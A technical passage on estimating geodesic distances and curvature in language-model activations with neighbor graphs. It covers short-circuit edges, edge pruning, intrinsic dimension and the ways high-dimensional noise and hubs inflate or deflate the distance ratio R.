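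The unfolded path can also reveal problems with a sample. If it is far from the straight line between its endpoints, the original path probably went around a gap. If the estimates in the two directions differ greatly, the points may be too sparse for the manifold's curvature.

### Uneven sampling density

Some regions of activation space usually contain many more sample points than others. The graph's edge weights determine whether this uneven sampling changes the limit of the graph distance.

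In *Shortest path distance in random k-nearest neighbor graphs*, Alamgir and von Luxburg (2012) studied unweighted kNN graphs, where the length of a path is the number of its edges. They proved that the shortest-path length, suitably rescaled, converges to a distance that weights each part of a path by p^(1/d), where p is the local density of the sample and d is the dimension. For N points, the typical edge length is proportional to (k/(Np))^(1/d), so edges are shorter where data are dense, and crossing a given distance there takes more of them.

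Shortest paths in these graphs therefore tend to run through sparse regions. If a direct route of length 10 crosses a two-dimensional region 100 times denser than its surroundings, its weighted length is 10 × √100 = 100, in units where the surroundings have density 1. A detour of length 30 through the surroundings has a weighted length of 30, so the shortest path follows the detour. In a simulation with 2,000 points, k = 10 and two dense squares in a sparse background, Isomap with unweighted edges stretched the squares and compressed the background, even though the original data were flat.

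The effect weakens as the intrinsic dimension d rises, because the exponent 1/d shrinks differences in density. If d were 20 in the example above, the direct route's weighted length would be 12.6, much shorter than the detour's. The effect also disappears if the density is nearly uniform. It doesn't occur in unweighted graphs built with the radius rule, because their maximum edge length is the same everywhere.

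When edges are weighted by their Euclidean length, the limiting graph distance does not depend on the sampling density. Edges are shorter in denser regions, but a path needs proportionally more of them, so its total length stays the same. Alamgir and von Luxburg prove a general convergence theorem for weights that depend on edge length, and in the Euclidean case the limit is the ordinary length of the shortest path. The theorem assumes that k grows slightly faster than log N but more slowly than N, that the density varies smoothly and stays above some positive minimum, and that the path keeps away from the region's boundary. It applies to d-dimensional regions of flat d-dimensional space and does not cover curved manifolds inside a larger space.

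Trosset and Büyükbaş prove convergence on curved manifolds for graphs built with the radius rule and Euclidean weights. The sampling can be arbitrarily uneven, as long as every patch of the manifold has nonzero probability. Neither result covers the weights in *PersonaManifold*, which depend on an edge's direction as well as its length.

Even with Euclidean weights, density affects the error in a finite sample. The covering radius is set by the largest gap anywhere on the manifold, so one sparse region weakens the guarantee for every pair of points. In a kNN graph, edges are also longer in sparse regions, so the chord error is larger there if the curvature is the same.

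### Why convergence does not certify a sample

Trosset and Büyükbaş state a version of the theorem with explicit numbers. It uses the smallest radius of curvature of any geodesic on the manifold, r₀, and the minimum branch separation, s₀. The second is the largest distance such that any two points closer than s₀ in a straight line are within πr₀ of each other along the manifold. Every graph distance is guaranteed to be within a fraction λ of the true distance if

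- r is less than s₀,
- r is less than (2/π) r₀ √(24λ), and
- every point of the manifold is within λr/4 of a sample point, measured along the manifold.

On a sphere of radius 1, r₀ is 1 and the condition on s₀ always holds. To guarantee errors below 5%, r must be less than 0.70 and every point on the sphere must be within about 0.009 of a sample point. The sphere's area is more than 50,000 times the area that one sample point can cover, so this takes more than 50,000 points, even if they are perfectly placed. Guaranteeing errors below 10% takes more than 6,500. Trosset and Büyükbaş say that dense sampling is "rarely possible in practice".

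For activations, an analyst can't check the conditions, because r₀, s₀, the reach and ε all describe the unknown manifold. The distance from each data point to its nearest neighbor is easy to compute, but ε also depends on regions with no data points. Trosset and Büyükbaş prove that independent random points eventually cover the manifold to any required precision, but how many points this takes depends on the probability of the least likely patch. Their result doesn't apply when researchers choose prompts from a list instead of drawing them at random, as they often do.

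Even a larger sample can't determine geodesic distances by itself, because a smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points in a space of two or more dimensions and be arbitrarily long between them. The same sample is therefore consistent with both a short geodesic and a very long one. To rule out the long one, an analyst has to assume a limit on the curvature or a minimum reach, and the data alone can't justify that assumption.

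An estimate can be accurate even when the conditions fail. In the five-point semicircle with r = 1, the covering radius is 0.39, above the zigzag bound's limit of r/4 = 0.25, but the graph distance between the two ends is still within 2.6% of the true geodesic distance.

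## What does a short-circuit edge do to the estimate?

A short-circuit edge joins two points that are close in activation space but far apart along the manifold. Paths can then cross space that the manifold doesn't occupy, so graph distances are too short. One such edge can change many distances, and a strongly curved manifold can have an estimated R close to 1 as a result.

### How one edge crosses a gap

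A neighbor rule uses only straight-line distances, so it doesn't distinguish a neighbor on the same fold from a point on the next one. For example, an arc of radius 1 that covers 300 degrees of a circle is shaped like a letter C. Its ends are 5.24 apart along the arc but only 1.00 apart in a straight line, so their true R is 5.24. If an edge joins the ends, their graph distance is 1.00 and their estimated R is 1.

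Suppose 31 points lie 10 degrees apart along this arc, so the straight-line distance between adjacent points is 0.17. Under the radius rule, any r from 0.18 to just below 1 gives a connected graph with no edge across the gap. Sparser sampling raises the lower end of this range. Six points spaced 60 degrees apart are the corners of a regular hexagon, so the two ends of the arc are 1.00 apart, the same distance as adjacent points. Any r that connects the arc then also connects its two ends, and the sample is identical to six evenly spaced points from a complete circle.

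Noise lowers the upper end of the range. If a stray point lies halfway between the ends, 0.5 from each, a path can cross the gap once r reaches 0.5.

One false edge can shorten the paths between many pairs of points, because any path can go through it. If the 31 points have edges only between adjacent ones, adding an edge between the ends shortens the path for every pair at least 180 degrees apart along the arc, which is 91 of the 465 pairs. The average R over all pairs falls from 1.34 to 1.16, so one edge out of 31 removes about half of the amount by which R exceeds 1.

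### The dispute over Isomap's stability

Balasubramanian and Schwartz (2002), in *The Isomap Algorithm and Topological Stability*, showed that short-circuit edges can make Isomap fail on its best-known example, the Swiss roll. They used the original code and 1,000-point dataset, with edges between points up to r = 5 apart. Isomap unrolled the clean data correctly. They then added Gaussian noise to every coordinate, with a standard deviation equal to 2% of the shortest side of the data's bounding box. At the same r, the map had large folds and preserved neither the distances nor the layout of the sheet. Noise of 1% also caused failures, but they did not study systematically when these occurred.

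They concluded that the method was "topologically unstable". They thought a much smaller r would not solve the problem, because it could break the manifold into many pieces. Choosing r correctly would require knowing the manifold's overall shape, which is what an analyst hopes to learn from the algorithm. They came from research on flattening maps of the brain's cortex, where researchers usually checked by hand for false links between opposite banks of a fold.

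Tenenbaum and colleagues replied in the same issue that r = 5 was too large for the noisy data. An r between 4.3 and 4.6 unrolled the roll correctly at the same noise level. They also measured the noise differently, as about 7.5% of the distance between neighboring layers, because that distance determines how easily short circuits form.

Their reply also gave a way to choose r without knowing the shape. For each r, the analyst computes the share of points outside the largest connected piece of the graph and the share of variation in the graph distances that a flat two-dimensional map misses. A good r keeps both low. The usable range was about 3.5 to 6.2 on the clean roll, but only 3.5 to 4.6 on the noisy roll. Within that narrower range, the map missed at most 1% of the variation, compared with 25% at r = 5.

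The method worked on the 1,000-point roll as long as the noise was below about 12% of the distance between layers. With 2,000 points the limit rose to 20%, since denser data allow a smaller r. According to the reply, if noise never moves a point by more than c, the largest safe r falls by 2c, because two points can each move c toward the other. For the arc, noise of up to 0.1 would lower the largest safe r from 1.0 to 0.8.

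The reply shows that Isomap can tolerate moderate noise, but its method for choosing r is less suitable for measuring curvature. The method favors graphs whose distances fit a flat map, so it assumes that the manifold has little intrinsic curvature. It also depends on the number of dimensions in the map. If the Swiss roll were mapped in three dimensions instead of two, a graph with an edge between every pair of points would fit perfectly, because its distances would be the straight-line distances in three-dimensional space. An analyst who doesn't know the intrinsic dimension of a set of activations could therefore select a graph full of short circuits. Tenenbaum and colleagues described noise that a smaller r can't handle as a problem for future research.

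### Why a low ratio is weak evidence of flatness

Adding an edge to a graph can't lengthen any shortest path, because every old path is still available. It doesn't change straight-line distances either, so a short circuit can lower an estimated R but can't raise it. An R well above 1 must therefore come from curvature, a hole or another kind of error, such as noise that lengthens paths. If R is close to 1, the manifold may be nearly flat, or a few false edges may have shortened the paths around its bends.

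This argument compares the same graph with and without one edge. But in a kNN graph, a false neighbor also takes one of a point's k places and may displace a true neighbor, which can lengthen other paths.

Tests for intrinsic curvature don't have the same protection, because they compare graph distances with one another. An edge between the ends of the arc lowers R and also turns the graph into a ring. Like any loop, the ring can produce negative eigenvalues in Isomap's matrix B, which an analyst might mistake for a sign of intrinsic curvature.

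### The smallest k that connects the graph

A common way to avoid short circuits is to use the smallest k that keeps the graph connected, as Modell and colleagues did for the years in GPT-2. Smaller neighborhoods make false edges less likely, but the points that are hardest to connect determine k for the whole data set.

Under the radius rule, a single outlier can create a short-circuit edge. If a stray point is 1.1 from its nearest neighbor, r must be at least 1.1 to connect it to the graph, and an r that large also joins the ends of the 300-degree arc.

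A single outlier causes less trouble in a kNN graph, because it always gets edges to its own nearest points, but a small, tight group can still make the required k too large. Suppose ten nearly identical points lie 1 unit outside the middle of the arc. The nine nearest neighbors of each are the other members of the group, so the group stays separate until k reaches 10. The 31 points on the arc would be connected at k = 2, and the false edge between the ends appears by k = 7. The smallest k that connects everything therefore gives the ends an R of 1. Nearly identical prompts could produce such a group of activations.

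The edge that first connects the graph may also be a false one. Suppose the sample has no points between 110 and 190 degrees along the arc. The two halves are then 1.29 apart across this gap but only 1.00 apart at the arc's ends. As r grows, the graph first becomes connected at r = 1, through a false edge between the ends. The path between the points at 110 and 190 degrees goes through this edge and has a length of 4.69, so their estimated R is 3.65, although the true value is 1.09. Without the false edge, the two points would have no path between them, so requiring a connected graph has replaced a missing distance with a badly wrong one.

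If the analyst uses a smaller k and accepts a graph in several pieces, the average R leaves out every pair whose points are in different pieces. Keeping only the largest piece means that R describes only that part of the data.

### Removing edges by their place in the graph

Another approach is to build a graph with many edges and then remove the false ones. *Recovering Manifold Structure Using Ollivier-Ricci Curvature* (Saidi, Hickok and Blumberg, 2024) finds candidates for removal by comparing the neighbors of an edge's two endpoints, x and y. The endpoints share many neighbors if they are on the same patch of the manifold, but if the edge connects two separate folds, the neighbors of x are far from those of y.

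Ollivier-Ricci curvature measures this difference. To calculate it for the edge between x and y, spread one unit of mass evenly over the neighbors of x, leaving out y. Then find the cheapest way to move it so that it is spread evenly over the neighbors of y, leaving out x. If W is the average number of edges that the mass must cross, the edge's curvature is

κ = 1 − W.

If the two sets of neighbors are identical, W is 0 and κ is 1. On an isolated bridge, all the mass must travel from a neighbor of x to x, then to y, then to a neighbor of y. That takes three steps, so κ is −2.

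The algorithm, called ORC-ManL, then works as follows:

1. Mark every edge whose κ is at or below a threshold, which is −0.2 at the paper's settings.
2. Temporarily remove all the marked edges.
3. For each marked edge, find the shortest path between its ends in the remaining graph, using Euclidean lengths.
4. Delete the edge permanently if this detour is longer than about 13.1r. Otherwise, put it back.

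The last two steps matter because some legitimate edges also have very negative κ. Saidi and colleagues tested the method on ten noisy shapes, five in the plane and five surfaces in three-dimensional space. They compared it with simpler rules, including removing the longest edges and removing edges whose midpoints lie in sparse regions:

| Rule | False edges removed, plane | Good edges removed, plane | False edges removed, surfaces | Good edges removed, surfaces |
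|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORC-ManL | 100% | 0% | 89–100% | 0% |
| Curvature threshold only | 100% | 11–14% | 99–100% | 13–18% |
| Longest edges | 0–100% | 0–9% | 27–89% | 2–35% |
| Low density at midpoint | 0–100% | 0–6% | 1–30% | 8–64% |

The simpler rules performed worse than ORC-ManL, even though their length and density thresholds were tuned separately for each shape while ORC-ManL used the same settings throughout. Isomap failed to unroll a noisy Swiss roll from the original graph but succeeded after pruning. Still, for one pair of surfaces, ORC-ManL removed an average of 89% of the false edges, and one remaining false edge can be enough to change many distances.

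Saidi and colleagues checked whether removing edges with negative curvature would damage manifolds that are themselves negatively curved. They computed κ for 2,000 points from each of three surfaces, with negative, zero and positive intrinsic curvature, and found that the distributions were nearly the same.

The detour test fails when a fold is short compared with r. On the 300-degree arc, the detour between the ends is only about 5.2, so the rule can delete a false edge there only if r is below 0.40. If r is 1, the edge that joins the ends stays in the graph. The test can also remove good edges. Raising λ, one of the settings, which controls how long a detour must be, from 0.01 to 0.5 made the algorithm delete 13% to 16% of the good edges on four test shapes.

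The supporting theorems assume a compact manifold without a boundary, a graph built with the radius rule, and noise that shrinks to zero. As the noise shrinks, the probability that every false edge has κ of at most −1 approaches 1. The experiments don't meet all of these assumptions, because they used kNN graphs and some of the shapes, such as the Swiss roll, have boundaries.

There is also little evidence about how accurately the method prunes graphs of high-dimensional data, where nobody knows which edges are false. On images of handwritten digits, ORC-ManL removed 14.9% of the edges between different digits and 7.9% of those within the same digit. Saidi and colleagues warn against reading these figures as accuracy, because an edge between different digits may be legitimate and an edge within one digit may be false.

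### Limiting how sharply a path can turn

An analyst can keep every edge and forbid paths that turn too sharply. A path that jumps between layers of a Swiss roll usually has to leave its layer at a steep angle. Arias-Castro and Le Gouic define the curvature of a path at a point as 1 divided by the radius of the circle through that point and the points just before and after it. If the two edges that meet at the point form an angle of less than 90 degrees, they set the curvature to infinity. The constrained distance is the length of the shortest path whose curvature never exceeds a chosen limit.

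Suppose a path follows a layer of radius 1 in steps of 0.05 and then jumps 0.1 straight across to the next layer. The path's curvature is 1 along the layer and about 17.9 at the jump. A curvature limit of 2 would allow the path to follow the layer but not make the jump.

The constraint doesn't exclude the false edge between the ends of the 300-degree arc. Both ends lie on the same circle of radius 1, so a path that crosses the gap has a curvature of 1 there, just as it does along the arc. Any limit loose enough to allow the arc therefore also allows the false edge. The method can detect false edges that leave the manifold at a steep angle, but it misses those that smoothly continue the manifold's course.

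Sparse sampling can also make ordinary zigzags in a path look like sharp turns. If a point on a path with steps of about r is displaced sideways by ε, the path's direction changes by roughly ε/r over a length r, which adds a curvature of about ε/r². Arias-Castro and Le Gouic prove that constrained graph distances exceed the corresponding manifold distances by a fraction of at most 6ε/r, if the curvature limit is loosened by an amount that includes a multiple of ε/r². If ε is 0.001, ε/r² is 0.1 for r = 0.1 but 10 for r = 0.01. Short edges therefore require a limit so loose that it may no longer exclude jumps. The result also assumes that the points lie exactly on the manifold.

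*Multiple Manifold Clustering Using Curvature Constrained Path* (Babaeian, 2018) uses constrained paths to separate surfaces that intersect. The algorithm modifies Dijkstra's method to extend a path only if the next turn is within a set limit. It then groups points by which of several randomly chosen landmarks they can reach. Across eight artificial data sets, it put 97% to nearly 100% of points on the correct surface after a few ambiguous points near the intersections were removed. A method based on ordinary shortest paths scored between 50% and 97% on the six sets where it produced a result.

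These scores show that the constraint can keep paths on one surface, but they don't measure errors in distance. The algorithm also stores only one route to each point. If that route arrives from a direction that allows no further step, the algorithm can miss a slightly longer route that could have continued.

Babaeian found that a loose limit merges separate surfaces and a tight one fails to capture their shape. More noise also makes allowed paths more likely to cross from one surface to another. Babaeian suggests using a small number of labeled points to choose the limit, but an analyst trying to discover the shape of a set of activations may not have any.

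### Removing edges through sparse regions

Density-based rules assume that false edges cross regions with few data points. They miss false edges when noise fills the space between two folds, and they delete true edges where the manifold is thinly sampled. The second error could occur in any region of activation space that the researchers' prompts rarely reached. As the table shows, the density rule missed at least 70% of the false edges on surfaces and removed up to 64% of the true ones.

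Yousefi, Khansari and colleagues (2024), in *Density-Based Isometric Mapping*, restrict each point's neighbors with a Parzen-Rosenblatt window, a standard tool for estimating density from nearby points, to make the neighborhoods more uniform. They tested the method mainly on medical images. Predictions from the resulting maps were 80.9% accurate for pneumonia and between 61.4% and 88.4% accurate for outcomes in three groups of lung cancer patients, the highest scores among the methods they compared. A map can be useful for prediction even if its distances are wrong, so these results don't establish that restricting neighbors this way improves estimates of R.

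### Pruning toward an expected shape

All these repairs can lengthen graph distances, so they can make flat data look curved as well as reveal real curvature. Suppose an analyst deletes every edge that crosses a slit in a flat sheet. Two points directly across the slit from each other, each 0.1 from it and 0.5 along it from the nearest end, are 0.2 apart in a straight line. The path around the end is at least 1.02 long, so their estimated R is at least 5.1.

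The risk is greatest when the analyst knows what shape to expect and keeps removing edges until it appears. At least one study of a language model involved pruning edges by hand. In an extreme case, the data could be 100 random unit vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions, numbered arbitrarily from 1 to 100. All pairs are about 1.41 apart. If the analyst keeps only the edges between consecutively numbered points, the graph becomes a single chain, and R for any two points is close to the difference between their numbers. The average R is about 34, and graph distance matches the numbering almost perfectly, although the data contain no curve.

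If the numbers were years, the same chain would look like a correctly reconstructed timeline. A pruned graph is therefore evidence of curvature only if the rule for removing edges uses neither the labels nor the resulting R.

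## Why can high dimension and noise make flat data look curved?

A neighbor graph can give an R well above 1 for data with no curvature. This happens when the sample is too sparse for paths through the graph to be nearly straight. In the extreme case, all points are about equally far apart. Noise also raises R when it pushes each point off the manifold in a different direction. Activations are prone to these errors because they have thousands of coordinates and researchers usually have only thousands or tens of thousands of samples.

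### Sparse samples in many dimensions

Paths across flat data zigzag between sample points, and the convergence theorem bounds their extra length only if the covering radius ε is small compared with the edge length r. For n points sampled uniformly at random from a manifold of intrinsic dimension d, *Minimax Estimation of Distances on a Surface and Minimax Manifold Learning* gives ε on the order of (log n / n)^(1/d).

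The exponent comes from volume, because a ball of radius ε covers a share of a d-dimensional manifold proportional to ε^d. Halving the gaps between points therefore takes about 2^d times as many points, which is roughly twice as many on a curve but about a million times as many in 20 dimensions.

The table below leaves out constants and assumes a manifold about 1 unit across. The last column gives the number of neighbors k needed to make edges four times as long as ε, as the zigzag bound requires. Edges in a kNN graph are about (k/n)^(1/d) long, so k has to be about 4^d log n.

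| Intrinsic dimension d | ε with 10,000 points | Points needed for ε = 0.1 | k needed with 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 36 | 37 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 650 | 150 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.4 million | 9,400 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 3 × 10¹¹ | more than the whole sample |
| 20 | 0.71 | 5 × 10²¹ | more than the whole sample |

At d = 5, each point would need an edge to almost every other point. The graph would then return straight-line distances, and R would be close to 1 whatever the shape of the data. With a more typical k of 10, the edges in every row are about as long as the largest gaps, so the theorem guarantees nothing. This matters little at d = 1, because paths along a noiseless curve can't zigzag. In higher dimensions they can, because the few points within reach usually lie well off the direct route.

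The theorem covers the worst pair of points, so typical errors may be smaller than these figures suggest. Still, Raval and colleagues avoid Isomap and related methods in their steering work for a similar reason. They write that local neighborhoods in high dimensions are very hard to define without enormous amounts of data.

### How many dimensions do activations occupy?

The relevant row of the table depends on the intrinsic dimension of the activations, and published estimates differ widely. Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, measured it around each token with TwoNN, an estimator that compares the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors. In d dimensions, the second distance is more than x times the first with probability x^(−d), so the median ratio is 2^(1/d). The median is 1.41 for a plane, 1.10 in seven dimensions and 1.007 in a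 hundred.

They sampled 60,000 token activations from a set of dialogues and applied TwoNN to the 128 nearest neighbors of each. In the last layer of RoBERTa, a 2019 model with 768 coordinates per activation, the median estimated dimension was about 7, and half the estimates fell between about 5.5 and 8. For BERT, a similar model, the mean was 9.9 on another set of dialogues and dropped to about 7.3 after one round of training to recognize emotions.

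More recent work on a larger model gives much higher numbers. Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, took the activation of the last token in each of 2,000 short excerpts and compared it with 15,000 reference excerpts. For Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 4,096 coordinates per activation, three estimators gave very different averages on the same data:

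| Layer | Maximum likelihood | Expected simplex skewness | Full correlation integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 38 | 41 |
| 16 | 27 | 108 | 135 |
| 31 | 21 | 77 | 97 |

The maximum-likelihood method uses only the distances from a point to its neighbors, while the other two also use the neighbors' positions relative to one another. When Domenichelli and colleagues tested all three on 15,000 points from a 100-dimensional Gaussian cloud, the maximum-likelihood estimates were far too low. This makes the higher figures for Pythia more believable, although a Gaussian cloud may be a poor model of activations. TwoNN also relies on distances to neighbors, so it may also underestimate dimension.

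The higher estimates also have a weakness, because each came from the 1,000 nearest reference points, a fifteenth of the reference set. If the data filled a 27-dimensional ball, the fifteenth of the points nearest its center would extend about 90% of the way to the edge, which is hardly a local neighborhood. Domenichelli and colleagues chose 1,000 points to get stable estimates, and they acknowledge that a stable estimate isn't necessarily local.

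Ruppik and colleagues warn that the absolute values of their dimension estimates depend on sample and neighborhood size, and they advise against comparing them across model architectures. Noise also raises the estimates. When they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 to each of RoBERTa's 768 coordinates, the estimate rose by more than one dimension.

Even the low estimates imply sparse sampling. With d = 7, the formula gives an ε of about 0.29 for 60,000 points. With Xu and colleagues' estimates of 15 to 23 dimensions for the characters in *PersonaManifold*, it gives an ε of 0.69 to 0.78 for 2,000 points. But most of these estimates describe varied text, and a narrower set of prompts may occupy far fewer dimensions. For the curve of years in GPT-2, the main risk is noise.

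### When all points are about equally far apart

In enough dimensions, the nearest and farthest points from any given point can be almost equally far away. This is called concentration of distances. Isotropic Gaussian data, which vary independently and equally in every direction, are a clear example. If each of D coordinates has a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between two points averages 2D, so the distance is about √(2D), but its standard deviation stays close to 1 however large D becomes. *Down with the Hierarchy* (2024), a study of search algorithms that use neighbor graphs, describes the same pattern.

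*Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between Gaussian points. In 300 dimensions, most distances were around 25 and none were below 20. In 4,096 dimensions, nearly all would be between 87 and 94.

A kNN graph turns these nearly equal distances into a large R. If the typical distance is L, two points without an edge between them are about L apart in a straight line, but a path between them needs at least two edges, each about L long. Their R is therefore close to the number of edges in the path, which is at least 2. With 1,000 points and k = 10, the graph has at most 10,000 edges for 499,500 pairs, so at least 98% of pairs have no direct edge. If n stays fixed while D grows, the average R approaches a value of at least 1.98. At any finite D the average is slightly lower, because each point's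 nearest neighbors are a little closer than L.

But Gaussian data come from a flat space without holes, so the true R is 1 for every pair of points. An average near 2 reflects the number of edges in the paths rather than strong curvature.

The radius rule fails differently, because a small increase in r takes the graph from having almost no paths to giving an R of 1 for nearly every pair. With 1,000 Gaussian points in 4,096 dimensions, an r of 86 would join only about two pairs, while an r of 95 would join almost all of them.

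Distances concentrate when the data vary in many independent directions, so a large ambient dimension D is not enough to cause concentration. Points on a flat plane are the same distances apart when the plane sits inside a 4,096-dimensional space. But concentration is already noticeable at moderate intrinsic dimensions. Among 10,000 Gaussian points in 20 dimensions, two typical points are about 6.3 apart, and the ten nearest neighbors of a typical point lie up to about 3.7 away. A graph path between two typical points therefore has only a few long edges, and its turning points are unlikely to lie near the straight line between them.

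Unlike isotropic Gaussian data, activations often vary much more in some directions than in others, which reduces the number of directions that matter for distance. Nielsen and colleagues tested five language models with roughly seven to eight billion parameters and did not find concentration in every Euclidean comparison. An analyst therefore can't assume that concentration does or does not explain a given R.

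### Noise around a straight line

Noise can raise R even when the manifold is a densely sampled straight line. An example is 101 points spaced 0.1 apart on a line of length 10 in 4,096 dimensions, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 added to every coordinate.

The noise in each coordinate is a tenth of the gap between points, but over 4,096 coordinates it adds up to move each point by about 0.01 × √4,096 = 0.64, more than six times the gap. Nearly all of this movement is at right angles to the line, because the line takes up only one of the 4,096 dimensions.

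If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, two points that were s apart on the line now have an average squared distance of

s² + 2σ²D = s² + 0.82.

The added amount is almost the same for every pair, with a standard deviation of about 0.02, because it is a sum over thousands of independent coordinates. It increases short distances far more than long ones. The distance between adjacent points grows from 0.1 to 0.91, while the distance between the two ends grows only from 10 to 10.04.

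This distorts distances in a neighbor graph because all its edges are short. With k = 10, a point's neighbors are usually the five on each side, so the longest edges span 0.5 units of the line. Each is √(0.25 + 0.82) = 1.03 long. A path from one end to the other needs 20 of them and has a total length of 20.7, so R is 20.7/10.04 = 2.06. With k = 30, edges span up to 1.5 units, so seven edges are enough and R is about 1.18.

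These values assume that two points get an edge only if each is among the other's k nearest neighbors. Under the more common rule, which requires this of only one of the two points, R is about 1.92 for k = 10 and 1.11 for k = 30. The values differ because edges from the end points reach further along the line, as they did on the five-point semicircle.

The same noise per coordinate does almost no harm in a low-dimensional space (again with edges that need both points' selection):

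| Ambient dimension D | Added to each squared distance | R with k = 10 | R with k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0004 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 768 | 0.15 | 1.27 | 1.04 |
| 4,096 | 0.82 | 2.06 | 1.18 |

For a long path whose edges each cover a length s of the line, R is approximately

√(1 + 2σ²D/s²).

Shortening the edges therefore makes the error worse, and adding data shortens them. If the line had 201 points instead of 101 and k stayed at 10, R would rise from about 2 to more than 3. This doesn't contradict the convergence theorem, which assumes that every point lies exactly on the manifold. But if R increases when an analyst collects more activations, the increase may be due only to noise.

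In a study of how a model represents years, "noise" would mostly be variation unrelated to the year, such as the wording of the rest of the prompt, because a model given the same prompt twice produces essentially the same activation. The calculation above assumes that this variation spreads thinly over thousands of directions. If it follows only a few strong directions, the added distance differs more between pairs, and a point can have neighbors that happen to share its wording. The data then look more like a sheet than a line, and the error depends on how densely the prompts cover that sheet.

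### Simulated circles and spirals

Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, tested how well several distances work under this kind of noise. They placed 1,000 points on a circle of radius 1 in 50 dimensions and added Gaussian noise to every coordinate. To check whether the circle was still detectable, they used persistent homology, which finds loops by growing a ball around each point and tracking the holes that appear and close.

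With straight-line distances, the detection score fell to zero once the noise reached about 0.2 per coordinate. At that level, the noise adds 2 × 0.2² × 50 = 4 to every squared distance, which equals the squared diameter of the circle. Distances through a kNN graph did only modestly better. Damrich and colleagues suggest that one edge across the circle is enough to destroy the loop. They also prove that if the number of points stays fixed while D grows, noise eventually makes up nearly all of every distance.

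Distances that average over many routes through the graph did much better. One is effective resistance, which reflects how long a random walk takes to go from one point to another and back, so a single stray edge changes it little. The circle was still detectable with effective resistance at more than ten times the ambient dimension at which straight-line distances failed, though it eventually failed too. But effective resistance isn't a length, so dividing it by a straight-line distance wouldn't give R.

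This experiment measured whether a loop was visible, so it doesn't show how far R was from its true value. A graph could double every distance and still show the loop just as clearly.

In a simulation from *Spectral Connectivity Analysis* (2008), noise could also shorten graph distances. The data lay near a spiral in a flat plane. Small random changes to the points sometimes opened a shortcut between two turns of the spiral, so the changes in graph distance fell into two separate groups. As the number of points grew, shortcuts became more likely, and the graph distance eventually approached the straight-line distance.

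Which of the two errors is more likely depends on the number of noisy dimensions. In a plane, a large enough sample fills the space between the turns, so paths can cross it in short steps. In thousands of dimensions, no realistic sample fills the region that the noise could reach. The noise moves each point in a different direction, and a path has to travel out to each point and back. Overestimates of R are therefore more likely for activations with noise spread over many coordinates, although false edges can still occur where two parts of the manifold come close together.

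### Uneven noise and hubs

If noise adds the same amount to every squared distance, it leaves each point's neighbors in the right order. Li, Kluger and Landa (2025), in *Recovering the Euclidean Geometry of High-Dimensional Data Under Heterogeneous Noise*, studied what happens when some points are noisier than others. If rᵢ is the squared length of the noise on point i, the observed squared distance between points i and j is approximately

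clean squared distance + rᵢ + rⱼ.

When some points are noisier than others, a point with little noise appears closer to everything than it should, while a very noisy point appears far from everything. In a simulation with 1,000 points near a circle in 10,000 dimensions, a small set of less noisy points became close neighbors of many others all around the circle. t-SNE, a standard method for drawing maps of high-dimensional data, broke the circle into several separate blobs.

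Points like these are hubs, which are among the nearest neighbors of very many other points. Nielsen and colleagues count how many points have a given point among their k nearest. The average count is always k, so if a few points have very high counts, many others have low ones. With k = 10, they call a point a hub if its count is at least 100.

Hubs also form without uneven noise. Gaussian data in many dimensions lie close to the surface of a sphere, and a point slightly nearer the center is slightly nearer to every other point. In 4,096 dimensions, a point whose squared distance from the center is two standard deviations below average is about 1 unit closer than usual to a typical point. Typical distances are about 90 but vary by only about 1, so this difference is enough to put the point on many lists of nearest neighbors.

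Nielsen and colleagues found hubs of this unhelpful kind when they used Euclidean distance to compare language models' internal representations. They recommend correcting for hubs before making such comparisons.

Hubs can change R in either direction. On a curved manifold, a hub with edges to distant regions creates many short circuits at once and lowers R. In data with concentrated distances, a hub gives many pairs a path of two edges where they would otherwise need three or four. This lowers R too, but only to about 2, so the data still look curved. Like any false neighbor, a hub can also displace true neighbors, which lengthens some paths.

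Many corrections for hubs rescale distances, which creates the same mismatch of units in R as the edge weights in *PersonaManifold*. Using the corrected distances only to choose neighbors, and keeping the original lengths on the edges, would avoid this mismatch. There would be fewer misleading edges, but their lengths would still include the noise.

Li and colleagues instead try to recover the clean distances themselves. Their method has four steps:

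1. Assign every point a different partner so that the total squared distance is as small as possible. Each point's noise counts exactly twice in this total (once when it receives a partner and once when it serves as one), so uneven noise doesn't affect which assignment is best.
2. If the sample is dense, partners are close together on the clean manifold, and the observed squared distance between them is almost entirely rᵢ + rⱼ.
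3. Repeat with different partners to get enough equations to solve for the noise on each point.
4. Subtract the estimated noise from every squared distance.

On the noisy line, this would subtract about 0.82 from each squared distance and bring most edges close to their true lengths. Very short edges would remain unreliable because the remaining random variation of about 0.02 is larger than the clean squared distance of 0.01 between adjacent points.

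Li and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks as both the sample and D grow, but the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension. If a high intrinsic dimension makes points sparse, even the best partners are far apart on the clean manifold. The method would then treat part of their real separation as noise and make short distances too short. Li and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on measurements of gene activity in single cells. For activations, it is probably best suited to cases like the years in GPT-2, where the intrinsic dimension is low and the sample can be large.

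### Projecting onto principal components

Projecting activations onto their first few principal components can remove most of the noise if the manifold varies more than the noise does. In the noisy line example, position along the line has a variance of 8.5, compared with 0.0001 for the noise in any one direction, so the first principal component points almost exactly along the line. Keeping only that component reduces R from 2.06 to about 1.

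Keeping more components brings the noise back faster than the number of dimensions suggests. The 101 points span at most 100 dimensions, so the first 100 components preserve every distance exactly, and R would still be 2.06 after going from 4,096 coordinates to 100. Even 50 components would keep more than half of the noise, because principal component analysis picks the directions in which this particular sample varies most. The number of components therefore needs to be small compared with both the number of points and D.

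Keeping too few components can remove the curvature the analyst is looking for. For points spread evenly along the semicircle of radius 1 from the earlier examples, the direction between the two ends accounts for 84% of the variance, and the perpendicular direction accounts for 16%. An analyst who kept enough components to explain 80% of the variance would keep only the first direction. The semicircle would become a straight segment, and R for its ends would drop from 1.57 to 1.

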